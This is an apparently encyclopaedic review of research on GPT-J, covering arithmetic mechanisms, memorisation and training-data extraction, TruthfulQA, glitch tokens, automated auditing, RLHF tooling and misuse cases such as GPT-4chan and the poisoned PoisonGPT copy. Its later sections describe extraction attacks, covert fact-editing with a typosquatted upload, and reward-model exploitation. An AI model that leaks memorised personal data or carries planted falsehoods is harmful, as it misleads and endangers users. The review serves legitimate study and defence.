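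A more direct test would be to rotate only the period-10 part of the sum's helix by 36 degrees at the last token, after layer 18. If the later layers get the sum from this helix, the last digit of the answer should go up by one for nearly every problem. If they mostly apply separate rules to the original numbers, the answers should change little or erratically. The best evidence would come from finding the missing step in the weights of MLPs 14 to 18. The Clock is the better description if those MLPs multiply the coordinates of the two numbers or do something equivalent. The heuristics account is better if they contain only a collection of rules that happens to produce a helix.

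Models may also differ in how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama 3.1 8B probably uses a modified method, and they note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B look different from those in GPT-J. For GPT-J, the most plausible reading currently is that the helix describes how the model represents numbers and the heuristics describe much of what individual neurons do with them.

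### Why researchers still chose GPT-J

Better open models existed by 2025. On the same two-digit sums, Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.0% and GPT-J 80.5%. Kantamneni and Tegmark still focused their paper on GPT-J, explaining that its MLP layers are simpler. Each neuron in GPT-J applies a fixed function to one weighted sum of the residual stream, so a single curve can describe its input. A neuron in Llama takes two weighted sums, applies a function to one and multiplies the result by the other, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. All the GPT-J experiments ran on one 48 GB graphics card and take about two days to repeat.

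The researchers in these studies worked mainly at universities, including Northeastern, ETH Zürich, the Technion and MIT. Their main experiments replace or remove activations, which is the fourth level of access, and only the study of Pythia's training needed checkpoints. Findings from a model chosen because it is easy to analyze may not hold as well in other models. The Clock account is most detailed for GPT-J and fits Llama 3.1 less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's more complicated MLPs explain the difference.

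## Memorised text and the influence of training data

When GPT-J gets a sum right, it may be using a procedure or repeating text that appeared many times in its training data, the Pile. Researchers can't tell from its activations alone how much each contributes, but because the Pile is public, they could compare the model's output with that data. The same comparison shows how much of the Pile GPT-J can reproduce word for word. Reproducing that text threatens privacy if it includes someone's phone number or address.

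### Exact copies

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains $s$ directly after some passage $p$ of $k$ tokens, and the model $f$ continues $p$ with exactly $s$:

$$[p\,\|\,s] \in \text{training data} \quad\text{and}\quad f(p) = s.$$

The model picks the most probable token at each step, so it gives the same continuation every time. In one example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable with four words of context only if the model completes "My phone number is" with every digit correct.

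Testing every passage in the Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers drew two samples. One was uniformly random, and the paper gives its size as 50,000 sequences in one place and 100,000 in another. A random sample contains too few heavily repeated passages to measure the effect of repetition. For the other sample, they grouped passages by length, up to 500 tokens, and by number of copies, and took 1,000 from each group. One group had 6 to 8 copies of each passage, for example, and another had 724 to 861. To find the copies, they sorted every position in the Pile by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other.

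This second sample had about 500,000 sequences. Each model received all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and had to produce those 50 tokens (about 25 words). The tests covered GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues left out GPT-NeoX-20B because its different tokenizer and training setup made it hard to compare with the others.

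On the sample with many repeated passages, the share that a model reproduced rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. GPT-J is 48 times as large as the smallest GPT-Neo, so the trend implies a difference of $19 \times \log_{10} 48$, or about 32 points. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a text continues, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on other web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's share also didn't grow with size, so better guessing can't explain the trend.

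Memorisation also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. Given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of passages with 100 copies.

GPT-J also reproduced more of the passages when the prompts were longer, 33% with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. If the trend is exactly logarithmic, each doubling of the prompt adds about ten points. Some memorised text therefore appears only when the prompt is long enough. This makes accidental leaks less likely, so Carlini and colleagues suggest that companies could limit prompt length. It also makes auditing harder, because an auditor needs passages from the training data to use as prompts.

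### How much of the Pile GPT-J has memorised

The percentages so far come from a sample full of repeated text. On the uniform sample, GPT-J reproduced the endings of 7% of the 1,000-token passages, compared with 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo and 2% for GPT-2 XL, which wasn't trained on the Pile. From these results and those for shorter passages, Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J can reproduce at least 1% of the Pile, or roughly 8 GiB of text, that GPT-2 XL can't. Earlier work on GPT-2 had identified only 600 memorised passages.

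The estimate is cautious in one respect. The test accepts only the continuation in the sampled passage, although the model may produce one that follows the same words elsewhere in the Pile. When the researchers accepted those as well, the count for passages with 100 copies doubled. On the other hand, much of the memorised text is harmless. The passages that models of every size had memorised were mostly program code and software licences. (The smallest model also memorised a conference notice that broke off at "United Kingdo", which GPT-J corrected.)

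The figure also reflects how EleutherAI prepared its data. Black and colleagues left duplicates in the Pile when they trained GPT-NeoX-20B because they had seen no harm in smaller tests and lacked the resources for large ones. They advise anyone deploying a model to remove duplicates, since this reduces leaks. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on three models with 1.5 billion weights. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, removing exact duplicates lowered the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because no removal method catches every near-duplicate.

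Google's T5 models, which learn to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, memorised about a tenth as much as GPT-Neo models of similar size. Meta trained its OPT models on deduplicated data that overlaps with the Pile. Even the OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. This may be because Meta prepared its data carefully, or because the data contained different text. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not have Meta's training set.

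### Extraction studies since then

An attacker usually doesn't have the training data, so they can't prompt a model with the real beginning of a passage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) therefore call text "extractable" only if someone can obtain it without the training data, and "discoverable" if the model completes it when given its real beginning. In one billion tokens of GPT-J's output, they found 591,475 different 50-token strings from the Pile. A run 500 times as long produced more than 30 million. Earlier attacks had seemed much weaker mainly because researchers had to check each suspected string by hand with a search engine, while this study used a program to look strings up in the Pile.

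The rate at which a model emitted memorised text was a poor guide to how many different memorised strings it produced in total. Memorised strings made up 0.22% of GPT-J's output and 0.45% of the output of Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model from EleutherAI's next series. But Pythia began repeating the same strings sooner, and in the longest runs GPT-J produced more different ones.

Nasr and colleagues also recovered more than ten thousand training passages from ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they confirmed the passages by matching them against nine terabytes of public web text. They could not count memorised passages that were in OpenAI's data but not in theirs.

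Researchers have since replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token of the true continuation. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the result is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so the model would reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts under ordinary random sampling. They count a passage as memorised if the result is above 0.1%. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that is also part of the Pile. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

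In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text from four commercial models despite their safeguards. The amounts ranged from part of one chapter to nearly a whole novel.

Exact matching can still miss a lot of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with a few small changes. The risk was generally higher for larger models, as with GPT-Neo. Conversely, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Lukas and colleagues that clues in a prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation. A model may correctly guess a continuation it hasn't memorised, which is why the comparison with GPT-2 was useful for GPT-J.

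### Common and rare numbers

Training data can also affect answers that aren't copied from it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-J calculates better with numbers that are common in the Pile. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears there, and how often two numbers appear within five words of each other. They then asked GPT-J 5,000 questions for each operation, such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. The prompts contained up to 16 worked examples, and they averaged the results over five random selections of them.

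The numbers 24 and 23 make a good comparison because they are almost equal in size but 24 is more common. GPT-J was asked to multiply each of them by 50 numbers, using five sets of examples, which gave about 250 attempts for each. Its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with 23, or about 50 more correct answers.

To summarise the effect for all numbers, Razeghi and colleagues used a performance gap:

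$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most common } 10\% - \text{accuracy on the least common } 10\%.$$

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent and the gaps in percentage points. The last column ranks problems by how often the first number appears near the correct answer. In the final two rows, "#" replaced the word "plus", so GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples.

| Task | Worked examples | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by first number and answer |
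|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Addition with "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 28.3 |
| Addition with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

The 77.6-point gap for multiplication means that GPT-J solved at least 77.6% of the problems with the most common numbers and at most 22.4% of those with the least common. Even the least common numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. The GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights solved fewer problems, and most of those they solved also involved common numbers.

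### Memorising or reasoning

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would be about as accurate with 23 as with 24, and that their results cast doubt on whether GPT-J reasons at all. They do not claim that a number's frequency in the training data causes the difference in accuracy.

That caution is justified, because common numbers also tend to be easy to multiply by. The most common numbers below 100 probably include 1, 2 and 10, while the least common are probably large and hard to multiply by, like 83. A pupil who had properly learned long multiplication would also make more mistakes with 83 than with 2. The gap based on the answer has the same weakness, since small answers are likely to be both common and easy. Comparing 24 with 23 avoids most of this problem, but it is one pair, chosen as an illustration.

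The frequency of numbers in the training data could also affect the accuracy of a model that uses a general method to add. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J places each number on several circles and adds by combining the positions. If training fixed the positions of rare numbers less precisely, this method would fail more often on them, so lower accuracy on rare numbers would not show that the model lacks a method.

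The study's unit conversions provide some evidence that GPT-J can apply a rule regardless of how often a number appears in its training data. To convert decades to years, the model only has to add a zero. With two worked examples it got 76.5% of these conversions right, and its accuracy was 38.8 points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. With 16 examples it got all of them right. To convert years to months it has to multiply by 12, and the gap between common and rare numbers was still 58.7 points with 16 examples. Razeghi and colleagues accept that the model may have generalised on decades, but say they may have counted the wrong terms.

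The multiplication results are hard to reconcile with a reliable general method, even allowing for the difference in difficulty, while the addition results are compatible with a method that works slightly less well on rare numbers. Neither result shows that GPT-J looks up whole answers in a memorised table, and Nikankin and colleagues' study of its neurons suggests that it uses a collection of partial rules instead. Razeghi and colleagues recommend taking the training data into account in any test of reasoning, because a high average score may come mostly from familiar cases. Determining the cause would require models trained on different data, or at least copies saved during training. Follow-up studies on Pythia took this approach to both term frequency and memorisation.

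### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about facts and ran an experiment to test the cause. For questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A program linked each name to an encyclopaedia entry, so different names for the same person were counted together. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile, took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

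The count is a rough measure. Of 300 documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, was a worse measure, and these counts had no relation to accuracy among facts whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" tested EleutherAI's models, from 125 million weights up to GPT-NeoX-20B, and the BLOOM models on two sets of general-knowledge questions. In every model, including GPT-J, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

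Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves, as sums with rare numbers may be, and found that they were not. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest facts, and EleutherAI's models showed a similar pattern when the prompt contained the right paragraph.

To test whether the relationship was causal, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again. Accuracy on those questions dropped, especially for facts that had originally appeared in many documents. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it required training a model nearly as large as GPT-J twice, which can't be replaced by downloading finished weights.

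Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and calculated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller as an example. The exact number means little, because both figures are thousands or millions of times larger than the largest model they tested and assume that only size changes.

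A remedy that needed fewer resources was to search Wikipedia and add the three best-matching paragraphs to the prompt. This helped EleutherAI's models most on rare facts. Similarly, stating a new fact in the prompt worked better than editing it into the weights. *CoLoTa* (2025), a later dataset for testing common-sense reasoning about obscure subjects, treats the weakness on rare facts as established and cites several other studies that found it. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model never stored the fact. Sharma and colleagues recovered answers by trimming GPT-J's matrices, and most of these were about facts that seldom appear in the Pile.

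### Why open weights were not enough

The studies of GPT-J's memorisation, arithmetic and rare facts prompted the model and compared its output with the Pile, without examining its internals. They needed the first level of access, reading the model's output, and the sixth, searching the training data. A paid API could in principle have provided the output, but nothing could have replaced the Pile. Open weights were still a practical advantage, because Carlini and colleagues generated about a million continuations and needed models that stayed the same and had no filters on their output.

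The need for access to training data is clearest in work on models whose data is unpublished. Black and colleagues expected to find the effect of number frequency in GPT-3 and the FairSeq models too, but could test neither without the training data, even though FairSeq's weights, unlike GPT-3's, were open. Kandpal and colleagues included GPT-3, but had to estimate its document counts by scaling up those of a smaller public collection. They reported the results in an appendix and warned of likely errors.

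The developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model from AI21 Labs, confirmed privately to Black and colleagues that they had trained it on the Pile. If they had announced this publicly, customers could have run Razeghi and colleagues' test on the model without access to its weights.

Researchers also chose EleutherAI's models because their training data was public. Razeghi and colleagues mention that the models were public but call the release of the training text more important. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) studies the smallest GPT-Neo, partly because its output can be checked against the Pile, its training data. It also reuses passages and counts published by Carlini and colleagues. Kandpal and colleagues also released their entity data for the Pile. Such releases help researchers who can't afford to search the Pile themselves.

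EleutherAI had promised to help people outside the large laboratories, but only some of these researchers were outside them. Razeghi and Logan were at the University of California, Irvine, with co-authors at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI. Kandpal was at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and one of his co-authors was at Google. Most of Carlini's group worked at Google, and several researchers on the 2023 extraction study worked at Google DeepMind. Black and colleagues nevertheless listed Carlini and colleagues' paper among the seven they credited to earlier open releases, in a passage about researchers who would otherwise have had no access to large models.

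## Tests of behaviour, retrained copies and misuse

If a false claim is common enough in the human writing used as training data, a language model that predicts the data well will repeat it, and a larger model may repeat it more often. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* on four families of models, one of which consisted of three GPT-Neo models and GPT-J.

### Questions that people answer wrongly

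Lin and colleagues call such claims imitative falsehoods and distinguish them from errors due to incompetence. For example, GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14812, when the correct answer is 152,643. Nothing in the training data favours that mistake, so a better model should make it less often. By contrast, plenty of text supports GPT-J's answers that SOS originally stood for "Save Our Ship" and that drawing a pentagram leads to possession by the devil.

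The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong and tried them on the largest GPT-3 model. They dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model.

An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a true answer to every question. The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The table gives percentages of answers, and its last column is the difference between the first and the third.

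| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 | 18.1 |
| GPT-J | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3 175B with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 | 36.7 |

A person with internet access gave 94% true answers, and 87% of their answers were both true and informative.

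Lin and colleagues found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. In GPT-J's family, the share of true answers fell by 16.8 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. However, most of the smallest model's true answers were uninformative, and GPT-J gave nearly twice as many answers that were both true and informative. About a fifth of each model's informative answers were true, so most of the fall comes from GPT-J attempting more answers, not from a lower success rate when it does. Between GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J, though, the share of answers that were both true and informative also fell.

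A multiple-choice version gives better evidence for the headline, because a small model can't gain by writing empty answers. For each question, the researchers took the probability the model gave to each of several prepared answers and computed

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum P(\text{true answers})}{\sum P(\text{true answers}) + \sum P(\text{false answers})}.$$

If the one true answer has a probability of 0.02 and two false ones have 0.05 and 0.01, the score is 0.25. GPT-J scored 12% lower than the smallest GPT-Neo on this version, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

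The researchers had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so the questions might have exploited some quirk of GPT-3, such as trouble with unusual phrasing. GPT-J helped to rule this out. The researchers had not selected the questions against GPT-J, which had different training data, yet larger models in its family also tended to do worse. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions was not the problem.

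The trend did not last in later results from outside groups, which covered four newer models: one from Anthropic with a prompt for helpful, honest and harmless answers trained into it; OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained on human preferences; OpenAI's WebGPT, which could search the web; and DeepMind's Gopher, whose developers had filtered the training data more heavily. All four improved on the original GPT-3 result. On the multiple-choice version, the largest Anthropic, InstructGPT and Gopher models did better than the medium-sized ones. Anthropic's model without the built-in prompt still got worse with size, which suggests that the decline came from training only to imitate text. Even where larger models did better, scores rose slowly with size. A straight-line extrapolation gave an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ weights a score of 48%, compared with 95% for a person, though Lin and colleagues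 expected faster progress in practice.

The test requires only text and, for multiple choice, probabilities, which are the first two levels of access. Lin and colleagues trained their automatic grader, a version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's API. Lin and Evans were at Oxford and Hilton was at OpenAI. GPT-J gave them a useful second case, but they could have done the work without it.

### Strange tokens and automated audits

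Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe a failure that ordinary questions would probably have missed. They found it at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while developing a way to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen completion.

As part of that work they grouped the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J using k-means, which places a number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Most groups had a recognisable theme, but certain odd tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up as the nearest to the centre of a group. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reported that the same tokens lay closest to the average of the whole vocabulary.

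GPT-3 shares GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so Rumbelow and Watkins could try the strange tokens on OpenAI's closed models. The replies included insults. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer each time. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though some of its other models still behaved strangely.

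A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found a web page that listed several of the strings alongside other usernames that had similar effects. The likely explanation is that these names were common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text it used to train the models. Their vectors would then have stayed close to their starting values, and the later layers would have had little training in handling them.

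Reading the token vectors requires the weights, so researchers found a fault in closed models by studying open ones. GPT-2 alone might have been enough to find it, as its weights were open too. GPT-J is more useful for finding the cause. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2 uses one table both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, while GPT-J has a separate table for each. GPT-NeoX-20B has a different vocabulary, and the commenters did not think it had the same problem.

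Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens by accident, whereas *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to search for failures systematically before a developer deploys a model. An auditor specifies a behaviour, such as continuing a harmless prompt about a celebrity with abuse, and an algorithm called ARCA looks for a prompt and an output that fit. The search is hard because very few of the many possible combinations fit. With GPT-J's vocabulary, three tokens can form about 127 trillion prompts. ARCA makes the search manageable by looking for the prompt and the output together.

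The researchers audited GPT-J among other models. The algorithm found derogatory completions about celebrities, French prompts that led to English text, and prompts that made a model produce a particular name. One of the prompts it found was "Barack Obama is a legalized unborn", which hardly anyone would type. The method can therefore show that a harmful output is possible, but not how often users would see it. Such searches generally use gradients to choose which token to change, so they need the fourth level of access.

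### Training from human feedback

One of the five directions in the GPT-NeoX-20B report was to use language models as reward models, whose scores EleutherAI hoped would be harder to exploit. The nearest thing to a test came from CarperAI, a laboratory that started inside EleutherAI in 2022 and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
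2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is
$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$
so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that people prefer A.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits how much it can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

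CarperAI wrote trlX, a software library for the third step. According to its project page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library can train models with up to 20 billion weights, including GPT-NeoX-20B, with standard software, and larger models with a toolkit from Nvidia. An earlier version of the page also listed GPT-J. The paper on the library, *trlX* (2023), gives the upper limit as more than 70 billion weights.

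The group then used trlX to repeat published work. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* (2023) describes the group's replication of an OpenAI study that trained models to write summaries people liked. The group also replicated Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Outsiders could now run and inspect methods that the large laboratories had developed on private models. The replications required the fifth level of access, changing the weights.

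The safety findings were few. According to The Decoder, when CarperAI and its partners announced plans for an open model that follows instructions, they claimed that training from human feedback "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias. The claim therefore can't have been based on results from that model. The most relevant result comes from the developers' comparison of two training methods. In PPO, the standard method, the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, while in ILQL it learns from a fixed set of scored answers. In ratings by people or reward models, ILQL's answers beat the baselines almost as often as PPO's did. ILQL also used a fraction of the computing power and was less prone to overfit to the reward model.

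That result is useful to anyone worried about models exploiting their reward, but it doesn't answer the question in the GPT-NeoX-20B report. Answering it would require several reward models trained on different amounts of human writing. Researchers would train a language model against each one and note when human ratings begin to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. If EleutherAI's hope is right, that point should come later for reward models built on better language models. CarperAI used the reward model as a tool in its replications and did not set out to test this.

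### GPT-4chan

People with other aims can also change the weights. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan, a copy of GPT-J that he had trained further on 3.3 million discussion threads from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and extremist posts. He had already let the model post more than 30,000 times on the board without telling its users that a machine was writing the posts. *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, a forum post that quotes Vice's report, gives a figure of about 15,000 posts for a single day, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day.

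Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and an argument followed on the site. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer accepted that someone might train and study such a model, but held Kilcher responsible for the unfiltered posts. KCramer then gave the model four harmless texts to continue, and three of the continuations were offensive, including a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, also objected to the free download. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, and proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement.

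Kilcher replied by asking for an example of a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and GPT-2 or GPT-J did not. Fortune's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan by Yannic Kilcher draw ethics questions* (2022) reports that he then complained, in a response to Oakden-Rayner, that he was "being elegantly ignored".

Hugging Face changed its position several times within days. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model online because he thought researchers could learn from it. It stayed up with warnings and without the tool for trying it in a browser. The company then hurriedly built a way to restrict access, and finally blocked the download. Its staff explained in *Conditions for availability* that they had found no licence or access control that would ensure people used the model only for research. They also said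 Kilcher had contacted them weeks before the release, and they should have asked him to wait.

By then people had downloaded the model over a thousand times and had put copies on the Internet Archive. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, notes that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and produce more text of the same kind.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* lists signatories from DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and many universities. The statement criticised the covert posting. It acknowledged that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as to detect it, and did not object to the release of GPT-J.

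Delangue also mentioned that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, and saw this as a sign of the test's limits. GPT-J and GPT-3 both did badly on that test, and even the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million weights, scores higher than they do. GPT-4chan's higher score is therefore no evidence that training on 4chan improved GPT-J's knowledge.

### PoisonGPT and WormGPT

GPT-4chan did not hide its nature, but in 2023 the security company Mithril Security prepared an altered copy of GPT-J that looked ordinary. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they used ROME, the method for rewriting single facts, to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was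 for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security revealed the alteration.

The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises hateful statements, differed from the original's by 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such tampering. ToxiGen is a weak choice for showing this, because nobody would expect a change to one fact about astronauts to affect it. The general point is still sound, since whoever tampers with a model can pick a fact that no benchmark covers. Comparing the model's files with those EleutherAI published would expose the change at once, but would also flag every harmless retrained copy.

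Mithril Security had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, as it was about to launch a product that certifies where a model comes from. A Hugging Face spokesperson nevertheless agreed that models need closer scrutiny, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and there is no record that it deceived anyone. The false name mattered as much as the edit, and Huynh and Hardouin concede that the name works only if users overlook a missing letter.

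WormGPT was an AI tool meant for criminals. Its seller announced it on a hacking forum in March 2023 and later told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had run on GPT-J since its launch. A researcher at the security company SlashNext had it write a fraudulent business email and found the result "remarkably persuasive", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminal AI tool WormGPT produces ‘unsettling’ results*. Reports that its maker had trained it on data about malware remain unconfirmed. One good email is weak evidence of how much crime the tool made possible, and people can write fluent emails without it.

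### Would withholding GPT-J have prevented this?

Leahy had argued in 2021 that keeping such models from bad actors was futile. He told VentureBeat that the falling price of convincing text "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

He was largely right about the general trend. Meta's OPT models and BLOOM were public by the summer of 2022, so the makers of PoisonGPT and WormGPT could have used other models in 2023. Keeping models closed did not stop criminals from using them either. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* suggests that some of WormGPT's competitors may have been just ChatGPT with a prompt to bypass its restrictions.

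Leahy's argument fits the people in these cases less well, because he was thinking mainly of governments and rich companies, which can train their own models. The YouTuber, the small security company and the seller on a hacking forum all started from a model that someone else had paid for. Without GPT-J, Kilcher could still have used GPT-2 or GPT-NeoX-20B in June 2022, but GPT-2 is much weaker, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI also released, is much more expensive to retrain. Leahy expected actors like these to cause less than 1% of the damage. Nobody measured the damage in these three cases, so they can't confirm or refute that figure.

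*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its code for training GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months earlier, with a 90% range of one to six months, and Meta would have finished its largest OPT model about two weeks earlier. These are one author's judgements, not measurements, but it is plausible that secrecy delays a skilled company only a little and a less experienced group more. Groups that can't train a large model have to wait for someone to release one.

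Kilcher considered it safe to release GPT-4chan because GPT-J already existed, just as Leahy had considered it safe to release a model like GPT-3 because GPT-3 already existed. The difficulty with this reasoning is that it would justify any small step, even if each one saves the next user some money, skill or effort, and a long series of them may add up to a large change.

Releasing a model's weights is also hard to reverse. Hugging Face stopped distributing GPT-4chan, but people who had already downloaded it went on sharing their copies. OpenAI, by contrast, patched ChatGPT for every user within weeks of learning about the strange tokens.

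## What the two models lacked and how Pythia was built

The way EleutherAI trained GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B repeatedly limited research on them. Carlini and colleagues left GPT-NeoX-20B out of their memorisation study because it differed too much from the smaller models, and Razeghi and colleagues could not find out when during training GPT-J became better with common numbers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of models that EleutherAI designed for questions like these.

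### Two models that don't form a series

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B have nearly the same design, and EleutherAI trained both on the Pile. But it used different software, different numbers of tokens, and different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Black and colleagues joined the two with a dashed line in their graphs to warn readers that they were not small and large versions of the same model.

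EleutherAI built a new tokenizer for GPT-NeoX-20B from the Pile and gave it tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so that program code takes up fewer tokens. The training token counts of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are therefore not directly comparable.

Differences between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are hard to explain. For example, GPT-NeoX-20B is much better at two-digit addition. It has more than three times as many weights, but it also trained for longer, and its tokenizer may split numbers differently. With only two models, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

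Researchers often treated GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the three GPT-Neo models as a series, although Biderman and colleagues note that they "strictly speaking do not form a suite". Carlini and colleagues tested four of these models and found that memorisation rises with size, but other differences between the models may have contributed to this result.

### The checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI published about 150 checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B, hoping people would use them to study how a model learns. It is unclear whether anyone published such a study. The work on editing facts, reading middle layers and function vectors used the finished model. EleutherAI also calls its training library GPT-NeoX, which can be confusing. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024), for example, follows "GPT-NeoX" models through training, but these are Pythia models with as few as 14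 million weights.

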